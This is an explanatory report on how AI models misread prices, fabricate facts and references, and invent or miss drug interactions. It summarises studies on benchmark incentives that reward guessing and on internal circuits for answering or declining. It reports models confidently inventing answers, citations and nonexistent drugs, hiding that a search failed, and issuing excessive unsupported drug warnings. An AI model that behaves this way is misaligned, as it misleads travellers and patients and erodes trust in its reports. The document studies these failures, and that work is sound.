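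Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, found similarly weak effects from descriptions. Kaye asked five small open models, each with at most about 8 billion parameters, to translate sentences between English and German and adapt the numbers, dates and times. Qwen3 4B did best on numbers, scoring 92% into German and 88% into English without hints. A small model built for translation scored only 22% and 37%. These scores measure each number's value and format together, so they overstate how often the value was wrong.

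Hints about the separators and other conventions raised the average score across all models and tasks from 50% to 53%, but did not improve Qwen3's numbers. Kaye also used ordinary code to correct the models' output, which lowered the average to 27%. Replacing a model with code helps only if the code handles both conventions.

Models are much better at comparing plain numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, found that comparing two numbers was so nearly solved that they used longer lists to make their test harder. An agent that has misread a fare as £203,000 will therefore correctly rank it as more expensive than one of £2,100, but this won't correct the conversion error.

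Comparisons become harder when the numbers have different units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart, but much less accurate when they were close.

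The models' answers reflected two separate cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, and the models did not seem to convert both quantities to the same unit first. For close pairs of lengths, these cues explained 76% of the variation in one Qwen3 model's preferences, while the true difference in length explained 2%. The researchers tested lengths and weights, not prices, but a fare of £1,950 per person and one of £3,800 per two-person cabin pose a similar problem. The cabin fare is lower, at £1,900 per person, but an agent that relied on such cues might choose the other cruise and overpay, though only by £50 per person.

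A wrong number in a model's working can also carry through to its answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) finds that when small models write out an arithmetic solution step by step, they get the final answer largely by copying a number from a particular position in the text. If larger models do the same, they would copy an extra zero from their working into the reply. The study doesn't test that, and it concerns arithmetic rather than shopping.

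None of these studies reproduces a hundredfold price error in a shopping agent. A faulty conversion or an unlabelled amount in cents explains such an error more directly, and there are concrete examples of both.

### The right number for the wrong thing

An agent can also copy every digit correctly but misunderstand what the price covers. A week's cruise might cost £290 per person per night, which is £2,030 per person for the week and £4,060 for a cabin shared by two. If the agent mistakes the cabin price for the price per person, it doubles the fare, and if it mistakes the nightly price for the weekly one, the cruise appears to cost a seventh of the real amount.

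These errors are usually smaller than those caused by separators or minor units, which makes them more believable. Few people would believe a cruise costs £2.03, but £290 for a week might look like a special offer. The errors can also compound, so an agent that read £290 as the price of the whole cabin for the whole week would be wrong by a factor of 14.

Taxes and fees cause even smaller differences. With a 20% sales tax, a price of £100 before tax becomes £120 at checkout, enough to change which of two similar offers is cheaper. In Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, a speaker says that finding the tax and other fees is part of the "guessing game" agents face on checkout pages designed for people. Stripe has a reason to stress this problem because it sells payment services for agents, but people also run into it when they compare prices with and without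 tax.

The "$" sign alone doesn't show which currency a price is in, since Stripe's list of minimum charges uses it for seven currencies, including the Singapore dollar and the Mexican peso. The size of a currency error depends on which currencies are confused. Reading Canadian dollars as US dollars inflates a price by less than a factor of two. Reading yen as dollars inflates it by a factor of more than a hundred, which is easy to mistake for a fault in the number format. But a currency error rarely changes a price by an exact power of ten, as a misplaced separator does.

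### A procedure for reading prices

No single clue is enough to read a price reliably. A program can avoid most of the errors above by combining the currency, the language of the page and the pattern of separators:

1. Keep the original text, including nearby words such as "per person", "per night" or "excluding tax", so that the number doesn't lose its meaning.
2. Identify the currency. A code such as EUR is best. If there is only a sign such as "$", use the shop's country as well. Then look up how many decimals the currency has.
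3. Note the language and region of the page. German text makes a decimal comma likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a shop may translate its text without changing its number format.
4. Examine the separators. If the price contains both a full stop and a comma, the last one marks the decimals, so "2.030,00" and "2,030.00" are both 2,030. If the same mark appears more than once, as in "2.030.000", it separates thousands. A single mark with one or two digits after it, as in "20,50", marks decimals.
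5. If a single mark has exactly three digits after it, use the currency. Euros have two decimals, so "2.030 EUR" should mean 2,030 euros. For a currency with three decimals, look at the language of the page and at other prices on it. A neighbouring price of "14,500" wouldn't help, but "1.250,500" would show that the comma marks decimals.
6. If the clues conflict or run out, record the price as unknown.

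The program can skip the separator steps if the shop provides structured data and has filled in the fields correctly. For an amount from a payment system or catalogue tool, the program should instead follow that system's documentation on minor units, because its number of decimals may differ from the standard.

The procedure has exceptions. Petrol stations in the euro area often show prices per litre to a tenth of a cent, such as 1.799 or 1,799. The rule for euros in step 5 would turn either into 1,799 euros. A program that reads unit prices needs a separate rule for them.

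Some prices can't be interpreted with certainty. Suppose the agent receives only "2.030", with no currency, no page language and no other price to compare it with. This means 2,030 under German rules but 2.03 under British ones. The final zero doesn't rule out the British reading, because 2.030 is a normal way to write a price in Kuwaiti dinars. Reddy and colleagues found similar ambiguity when they counted number formats in training text, and they discarded every number that fitted more than one format.

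A better model would not solve this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed. Knowing that the product is a cruise would rule out 2.03 in most currencies, but without such a clue the agent has to go back to the page, look at the checkout or ask the user.

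## Why a model states facts it does not have

Someone can correct a misread price by rechecking the page, but an invented deposit or opening time has no source page to check. Models invent such facts partly because of how developers train them.

### How an invented answer takes shape

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In doing so, it learns facts that its training text repeats often. It also learns the usual form of questions and answers, which is much easier because the same forms recur across millions of different facts.

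Suppose a traveller asks a model without web access what deposit a small cruise line charges. The question resembles many others about deposits, so the model gives a high probability to an answer that begins "The deposit is". An amount nearly always follows those words. If the model has learned this company's deposit, the correct amount gets most of the probability. Otherwise, the probability is spread over common deposits, such as £200, £250 or 10% of the fare. The software picks one, and the model continues the answer, perhaps adding that the deposit is non-refundable. The answer reads the same whether or not the model had learned the deposit.

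In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for, and they reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund whose initials don't match PGGB. None of them searched the web or said it didn't know.

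### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set out the best-known theory of fabrication in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2026.

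The argument about pretraining compares writing statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged come from the training text and are valid, and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

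error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

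The 2 in the formula comes from how the test is set up. Half of the test consists of errors, all equally likely, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model accepts an error only when it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes each error it accepts at least twice as often as that error appears in the test. The model can also go wrong by rejecting valid statements. If it is well calibrated, the statements it rejects make up about as much of its output as of the training text. The valid ones among them are too few and too improbable to account for that whole share, so errors make up the rest.

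A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore give a wrong date at a rate of at least 19% minus δ.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow a pattern, such as the spelling of plurals, and a model can learn the pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name, so the model has to have seen it. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate (sr), the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

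error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. The bound builds on a method Alan Turing developed for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many birthdays appear only once in the text, many others probably don't appear at all, and a pretrained model will supply dates for those too.

The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula gives a smaller minimum. With δ at zero, it is about 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for a million. For 10,000 it is below zero, so it doesn't limit the error rate.

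The bound fits some everyday experience. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears in many documents, but they are more likely to get a date wrong if it appears in only one obituary. The bound doesn't explain every kind of fabrication, though. Book and article references usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

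### When guessing pays

The two bounds describe a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to make it say fewer false things, and this can break the link between calibration and error. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still fabricate after this stage because of the tests developers use to compare them. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than declining to answer.

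They propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, then a guess with probability p of being right has this expected score:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer scores zero. Guessing then raises a model's expected score when p, its chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right about the cancellation deadline for a cruise raises its expected score by guessing if L is less than 1.5.

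| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed to guess | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 | Decline |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 | Decline |

(The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.) A traveller who is given a wrong deadline could lose the whole fare, while one who is told "I don't know" has to make a phone call. A model that has learned to answer as if the penalty L were zero is badly suited to that situation.

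In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. They then added a simple safeguard by having each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Their scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy with the safeguard, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked them higher without it, even though they made more errors.

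When the questions included the scoring rules, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections to the theory

Some tests reward guessing more than others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so guessing scores better than declining even when the model has no information about the answer. On an open question, like most of those shoppers ask, a random guess is almost never right, so guessing improves the score only if the model has some information about the answer.

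A more serious problem is that the theory doesn't show how much of the fabrication comes from incentives and how much from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this criticism, although it is presented as a complement to the theory rather than a correction. It proposes separating the two causes by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The SimpleQA experiment doesn't separate them either. It shows that scoring by accuracy penalises caution, but not that developers made their models less cautious as a result. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so they could penalise wrong answers however public leaderboards score them.

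*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that a language model cannot detect when it lacks a basis for an answer, so better tests would only teach it to produce "I don't know" as one more pattern of text. The paper is right that models learn to decline from examples, and a model could learn to do it at the wrong times. But the claim that models cannot tell when to decline conflicts with research on what happens inside them.

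Sources also disagree over whether fabrication is inevitable. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls it structurally inevitable because of gaps in the training data, opaque training and weak checks on the output. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, argues that models can always decline when uncertain. The paper gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that fabrication is avoidable in principle, but such a program would be too limited for planning a holiday. It remains unclear how many useful answers a practical model has to give up to avoid false ones.

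### Inside the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal signals involved when Claude 3.5 Haiku handles names it does and doesn't recognise. By default, the model declined to answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated signals for known entities, which suppressed the default and allowed an answer. When the researchers artificially activated those signals for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

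The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the requested fact. This might happen, for example, when a customer asks about a well-known cruise line's obscure cancellation rule.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation when they asked models about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and about ones they had made up. Models were more likely to invent details about the real items and more likely to decline to answer about the made-up ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item has left enough of a trace in the training text to prompt a guess. They did not look inside the models, so this remains a hypothesis.

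The most detailed later study is by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They worked with ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Just before a model wrote its first token, they compared two scores:

margin = score of the likeliest start of an answer − score of the likeliest start of "I don't know" or a similar phrase

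A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign of the margin matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or refuse to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those in earlier layers made the model more likely to answer, and those in later layers counteracted this, often too weakly. Amplifying the earlier components tenfold almost eliminated needless refusals, but amplifying the later ones even a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers, so there seems to be no simple way to adjust a model's caution.

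Some of their unanswerable questions had no definite answer at all, unlike questions about a fact the model never learned. Others were unanswerable because the researchers had removed a document needed for the answer. An agent that receives a pricing page without its price table is in much the same position.

A model can also fail to use a fact it has learned. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that in some failures the lower layers held too little information about the subject, and in others the upper layers picked out the wrong attribute.

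Training seems to matter too, since models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognise particular people. When the name was obscure, some models often answered "unknown", while others always wrote a confident biography.

### Why web search doesn't end it

A model with a search tool can look up the cruise line's deposit instead of recalling it. This prevents many fabrications, but only if the search finds the right page, the page contains the detail, and the model reports only what is on the page.

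If the search fails, the model still has a question of familiar form and no answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess in that case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the model gets a task that calls for a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour, so users should see fewer failures.

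A search can also find the right page but not the missing detail. *HalluHard* is the best source on this problem. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with each model, starting from 500 of the test's 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The models had to cite sources, and an AI judge checked a sample of their claims against the full text of those sources. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented software packages and functions. With web search, the average fabrication rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode.

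The results for research questions show which errors remained:

| Model | Web search | Faulty reference | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the faulty references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support. This was partly because many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the search results. The models found the right paper but made up what it said. On legal questions, search did not help GPT-5.2, and its error rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

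These percentages are much higher than a shopper should expect. The questions were deliberately hard, the models date from 2025, and the judge agreed with human reviewers on only about 88% of decisions about content. But the same pattern could easily occur in shopping. An assistant might say a cruise requires a deposit and link to the cruise line's real website, which never mentions one. A traveller who only glanced at the link would be reassured.

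Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, even though the model could have searched again when answering the follow-up questions.

Finally, the question may contain a mistake. "What time is the ferry from Rovinj on 16 June?" assumes there is a ferry that day. If there isn't, a search may still return a timetable for July, and a model that accepts the assumption can give a time from that timetable as the answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview handled false premises honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The test was designed to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often a mistake in an ordinary question will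 mislead the model.

Some errors that look like fabrications come straight from the search results. Shao describes how Google's AI Overview cited an April Fools' story about microscopic bees that power computers. A model that kept strictly to its sources would have made the same error.

### How often current models fabricate

Current models do much better than those of a year ago. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the broadest tests of what a model can recall, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including business, health and law. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

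By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. The two figures imply that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

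The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate. When they didn't give the right answer, they gave a false one 4% of the time and otherwise declined or gave a partial answer. By the same formula, Fable 5.2's rate would be over 50%, even though it got the most questions right. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, so a low rate is no sign of broad knowledge. For an agent that can open a page or ask the user, the Gemini models' tendency to decline may be more useful than a few extra correct answers from memory.

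OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. OpenAI also changed the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in both versions, so the improvement is better supported than either exact rate. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and found that it made substantially fewer errors than Sol.

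Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the questions were written. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that the model answered 12.1% of these questions incorrectly and expressed uncertainty on 55.2%. This is a good result for such obscure material, because the model mostly declined to guess.

None of these tests measures invented prices or booking terms. The closest evidence is Toolradar's test of software prices, but the wrong answers there were typically out of date rather than invented.

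### The facts most at risk

A small cruise line's deposit is the kind of fact a model is prone to fabricate. It is a specific amount, so there are many ways to get it wrong. The company may state it on only one page of its website, so it may appear in the model's training data once or never. A particular school's admissions rules and warnings about an unusual pair of medicines can be just as thinly documented.

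The company can also change its deposit at any time. The theory of Kalai and colleagues treats facts as fixed, so it doesn't cover this case. If a model learned last year's deposit and repeats it, the answer is out of date rather than invented, but the traveller can't tell the difference.

A model is also more likely to invent an answer when the answer has a predictable form. A deposit is nearly always a round sum or a percentage of the fare, so a model can produce a believable one without any information about the company. The list price of a popular phone is just as predictable in form, but it appears on thousands of pages, so a model is much more likely to get it right until the price changes.

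## Invented and missed drug interactions

Medicines can interact in several ways. One may block an enzyme that breaks down the other, which then builds up in the body. One may interfere with a transporter, a protein that carries the other into or out of cells. Their effects may also add up. For example, ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin both make bleeding more likely, so taking them together is riskier than taking either alone. *MARD* (2026), a paper on predicting drug interactions, cites an estimate that harmful interactions cause 5–10% of hospital admissions.

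UpToDate and LexiDrug, two reference databases for clinicians, grade pairs of medicines by letter. A means no known interaction, B no action needed, C monitor the patient, D consider changing the treatment, and X avoid the combination.

Drug-interaction databases can cover different interactions, weigh the evidence differently and use different severity scales, as Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*. A model's warning can therefore be correct according to one database but not another.

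Some of the data that researchers use to train and test models contains errors. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, criticise DDI-Corpus, a collection of over 5,000 interactions taken from medical texts. It labels the pairing of aspirin with the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen as either "no relation" or "advise", depending on the source article. It also lists warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated, although Coumadin is a brand of warfarin.

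An AI assistant can invent an interaction between two medicines that are safe together, or miss a real one. It can also accept the name of a medicine that doesn't exist and give advice about it.

### Missed interactions

In an early test, pharmacists at Long Island University gave the free version of ChatGPT 39 questions that their drug information service had received in 2022 and 2023. Only 10 answers were satisfactory, according to ASHP's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023), a press release from the American pharmacists' society that hosted the presentation of the test. Of the other 29 answers, 11 didn't address the question directly, 10 were inaccurate and 12 were incomplete, with some failing in more than one way.

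One question was about taking the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid with verapamil, which lowers blood pressure. ChatGPT replied that there were no reports of an interaction. But Paxlovid contains an ingredient that slows the breakdown of verapamil, and the combination can make blood pressure fall too far. The pharmacists asked for references with every answer. ChatGPT gave them in eight cases, and all eight included references that don't exist.

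Researchers at Hannover Medical School got a similar result with ChatGPT 3.5. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares the chatbot's answers with physicians' answers to 70 questions that health professionals sent to the school's drug information centre between June and October 2023. Three evaluators, who didn't know which answers came from the chatbot, all preferred the physicians' answers and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's.

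Both tests used models that are now about three years old, but newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, which covers a common skin condition, reports that 18–50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10–58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

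*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study by Bischof and colleagues that compared GPT-4 with three interaction databases on real patients' medication lists. The standard method found 280 clinically relevant interactions, while GPT-4 found 80. Ceylan and colleagues report that 90% of repeated prompts in the same study produced inconsistent answers.

Blotske and colleagues tested how the difficulty of identifying drug interactions changes with the number of medicines. They gave 750 scenarios, reviewed by three clinical pharmacists, to GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B. When the task was only to pick which of two medicines interacted with a third, the models were right 82–87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

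In the harder version, the model had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six medicines. MedGemma found it in 80% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 71% and LLaMA3-70B in 69%. Random guessing would succeed only 7–17% of the time, because four medicines make six pairs and six make 15. The models had clearly learned a good deal about interactions, but they still missed many of the dangerous ones. The paper's results imply that they missed 20–26% of pairs graded X, while its discussion gives 24–30%.

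Real lists are often longer. Blotske and colleagues put the average at 4–7 medicines for people living at home and 7–15 for hospital patients.

A model may also have to notice an interaction that the conversation only implies. *RxSafeBench* (2025) set 1,380 interaction cases in simulated consultations. DeepSeek-R1 handled 38% of them correctly and GPT-4 30%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% on contraindications, which are conditions that make a medicine unsafe for a particular patient.

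*Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a review, reports that models trained on medical texts did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training data ended. This is consistent with models being least reliable on facts that seldom appear in their training text.

Conventional software doesn't have this problem with the drug pairs in its database, because it looks them up. Connecting a model to a database can also help. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, GPT-4o working from memory gave the epilepsy drug phenytoin a D for its likelihood of causing liver injury. With access to a liver-injury database, it gave the correct score, A, which marks a well-known cause. (A is the worst score on this scale, which is separate from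 the one for interactions.) The study is about liver injury, so it doesn't show how much a database would improve answers about interactions.

### Invented interactions

Ceylan and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 gave far too many warnings. In September 2025 they sent it the medication lists of 101 intensive care patients at a Turkish hospital and asked it to report only interactions with a D or X rating. They then looked up the same lists in UpToDate.

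ChatGPT-5 gave 726 warnings, about seven per patient. UpToDate listed no interaction for 349 of them, or 48%. It graded another 297 as B (no action needed) or C (monitor the patient). Only 80 warnings, or 11%, were for drug pairs that UpToDate graded D or X.

The number of invented interactions is probably lower than 349. UpToDate may omit some real ones, and the researchers didn't count deliberate combinations, such as two medicines for high blood pressure, as interactions. The prompt didn't tell ChatGPT-5 to ignore such combinations. ChatGPT-5 also received no doses or test results, so it couldn't tell when a theoretical risk was irrelevant to a particular patient.

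Despite all these warnings, ChatGPT-5 missed 25 of the 84 interactions that UpToDate graded D, or about 30%. The paper's main sensitivity figure, 69.8%, measures how often the two systems agreed on a D or an X for patients who had a serious interaction, so it isn't a detection rate. The patient counts also conflict. The median of zero UpToDate interactions means at least half the patients had none, but according to the text, only 17 had no serious interaction. The counts of individual warnings are therefore more useful.

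Ceylan and colleagues cite a 2025 dental study by Tayeb and colleagues in which ChatGPT-5 missed far fewer interactions. Across 500 standardised cases, it detected 98.0% of serious interactions but gave a false alarm in 43.3% of the cases without one. It may have missed so few because the cases were simpler than intensive care patients' drug lists.

Medical training doesn't necessarily prevent false alarms. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude write 5,001 prescriptions with patient profiles, using two drug references. Open models then judged whether each prescription was safe for that patient. The table shows some of the results.

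| Model | Unsafe prescriptions detected | Safe prescriptions flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.1% | 33.4% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical model) | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 96.0% | 7.2% |

These figures also cover allergies, kidney problems, pregnancy and other risks, so they aren't rates of invented interactions. About half the safe prescriptions were near-misses that looked dangerous, which made false alarms more likely. Still, removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without the extra training, so they were making little use of it. The training taught Qwen3-14B to check the patient's details against one type of risk at a time, and it then detected more unsafe prescriptions while raising fewer false alarms.

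### Why long lists produce false warnings

A small error rate per pair can become a large one for a whole list. As *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* explains, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of medicines:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Ten medicines make 45 pairs. Suppose none of them interact, and an assistant wrongly warns about 2% of pairs. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gives at least one false warning is:

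1 − 0.98^45 ≈ 0.60

The person therefore has about a 60% chance of getting at least one false warning, even though the assistant judges 98% of pairs correctly. The next table gives the same calculation for other lists and error rates.

| Medicines | Pairs | 0.1% false alarms per pair | 2% per pair | 10% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 1% | 18% | 65% |
| 10 | 45 | 4% | 60% | 99% |

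To keep the chance below 5% for ten medicines, the assistant could wrongly warn about no more than one pair in roughly 880.

The 2% is only an illustration, and the intensive care study suggests a higher rate for ChatGPT-5. Patients in the study took about eight medicines on average, and ChatGPT-5 gave about 3.5 warnings per patient that had no match in UpToDate. Allowing for the varying lengths of the medicine lists, that is roughly 10% of drug pairs, although some of those warnings may have been justified.

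Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If a model wrongly classifies a medicine as straining the heart, it may warn about every pair that includes that medicine, so false warnings will cluster in some people's lists. At the same error rate, the average is still 0.9 false warnings per list of ten medicines, but clustering makes a given person less likely to get any, and those who do will tend to get several.

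### Medicines that don't exist

The ending of a drug's name can mislead a model. Under a World Health Organization naming system, many medicines of the same type share an ending, so a name ending in "-cillin" suggests an antibiotic related to penicillin. For *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to invented stems to make names such as "dimicillin". They asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, what the drug was or whether it worked for a particular condition.

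The models often treated the invented drugs as real, and some even accepted "tablecillin". They were more cautious about wholly invented words such as "dimiglimto", so the drug names' endings were misleading them. In the multiple-choice version, models could answer that the drug didn't exist, but the larger ones, including the Gemini models, were more likely than the small ones to choose the meaning the ending suggested. Two small models with medical training did worst on open questions. Asking models to reason step by step made them more cautious but slightly worse at recognising real drugs.

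To measure how much a model relies on endings, Mo and colleagues compared its confidence in a drug's definition for three kinds of name:

affix score = (invented stem with real ending − fully invented name) / (real name − fully invented name)

Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the ending is real, and 0.1 when the whole name is invented. The affix score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three-quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug. The researchers averaged the score over ten invented variants of each name.

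*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) is a summary from Ai2, which built Olmo 3, one of the models studied. It reports that a small version of Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the real drugs tested. For another 12–18%, the model seemed to rely on the ending of the drug's name. A leading commercial model probably knows more about each drug than one this small.

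Relying on the endings of drug names can also cause errors about real interactions. The antibiotics clarithromycin and azithromycin have similar names, but clarithromycin strongly blocks an enzyme that breaks down many other medicines, while azithromycin barely affects it. A model that has learned only the drug family could invent an interaction for azithromycin or miss one for clarithromycin. Mo and colleagues didn't test that pair, but they found that Olmo 3 described the antihistamine antazoline with facts about naphazoline, a decongestant.

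The models' answers rarely showed that they were guesses. Mo and colleagues examined 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, and 79% of them contained facts about a real drug. Such an answer is hard to catch because a reader who looks up the facts may find that they are true of another drug.

Mo and colleagues also cite *Drug or Pokémon?* by Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in which models mistook the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for drugs. So a model can take a name for a drug's even without a medical ending, if it appears where a drug name belongs.

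Instructions can help to varying degrees. Medical Economics (2025) reports on a study that planted fictional details in medical questions. Models accepted or elaborated on them 66% of the time on average, and 44% when the prompt urged caution. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models could answer "NA" when asked about invented species of microbes. GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the names as unknown, while a small Llama model recognised 8%. Although this test used microbes rather than medicines, it shows that a good model can decline to answer about a name it doesn't recognise.

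A model can also go along with a false claim about a drug even when it has accurate information about that drug. *When helpfulness backfires* tested this with brand names and generic names (the names of active ingredients) and found that models didn't reliably resist illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to spot the mistake.

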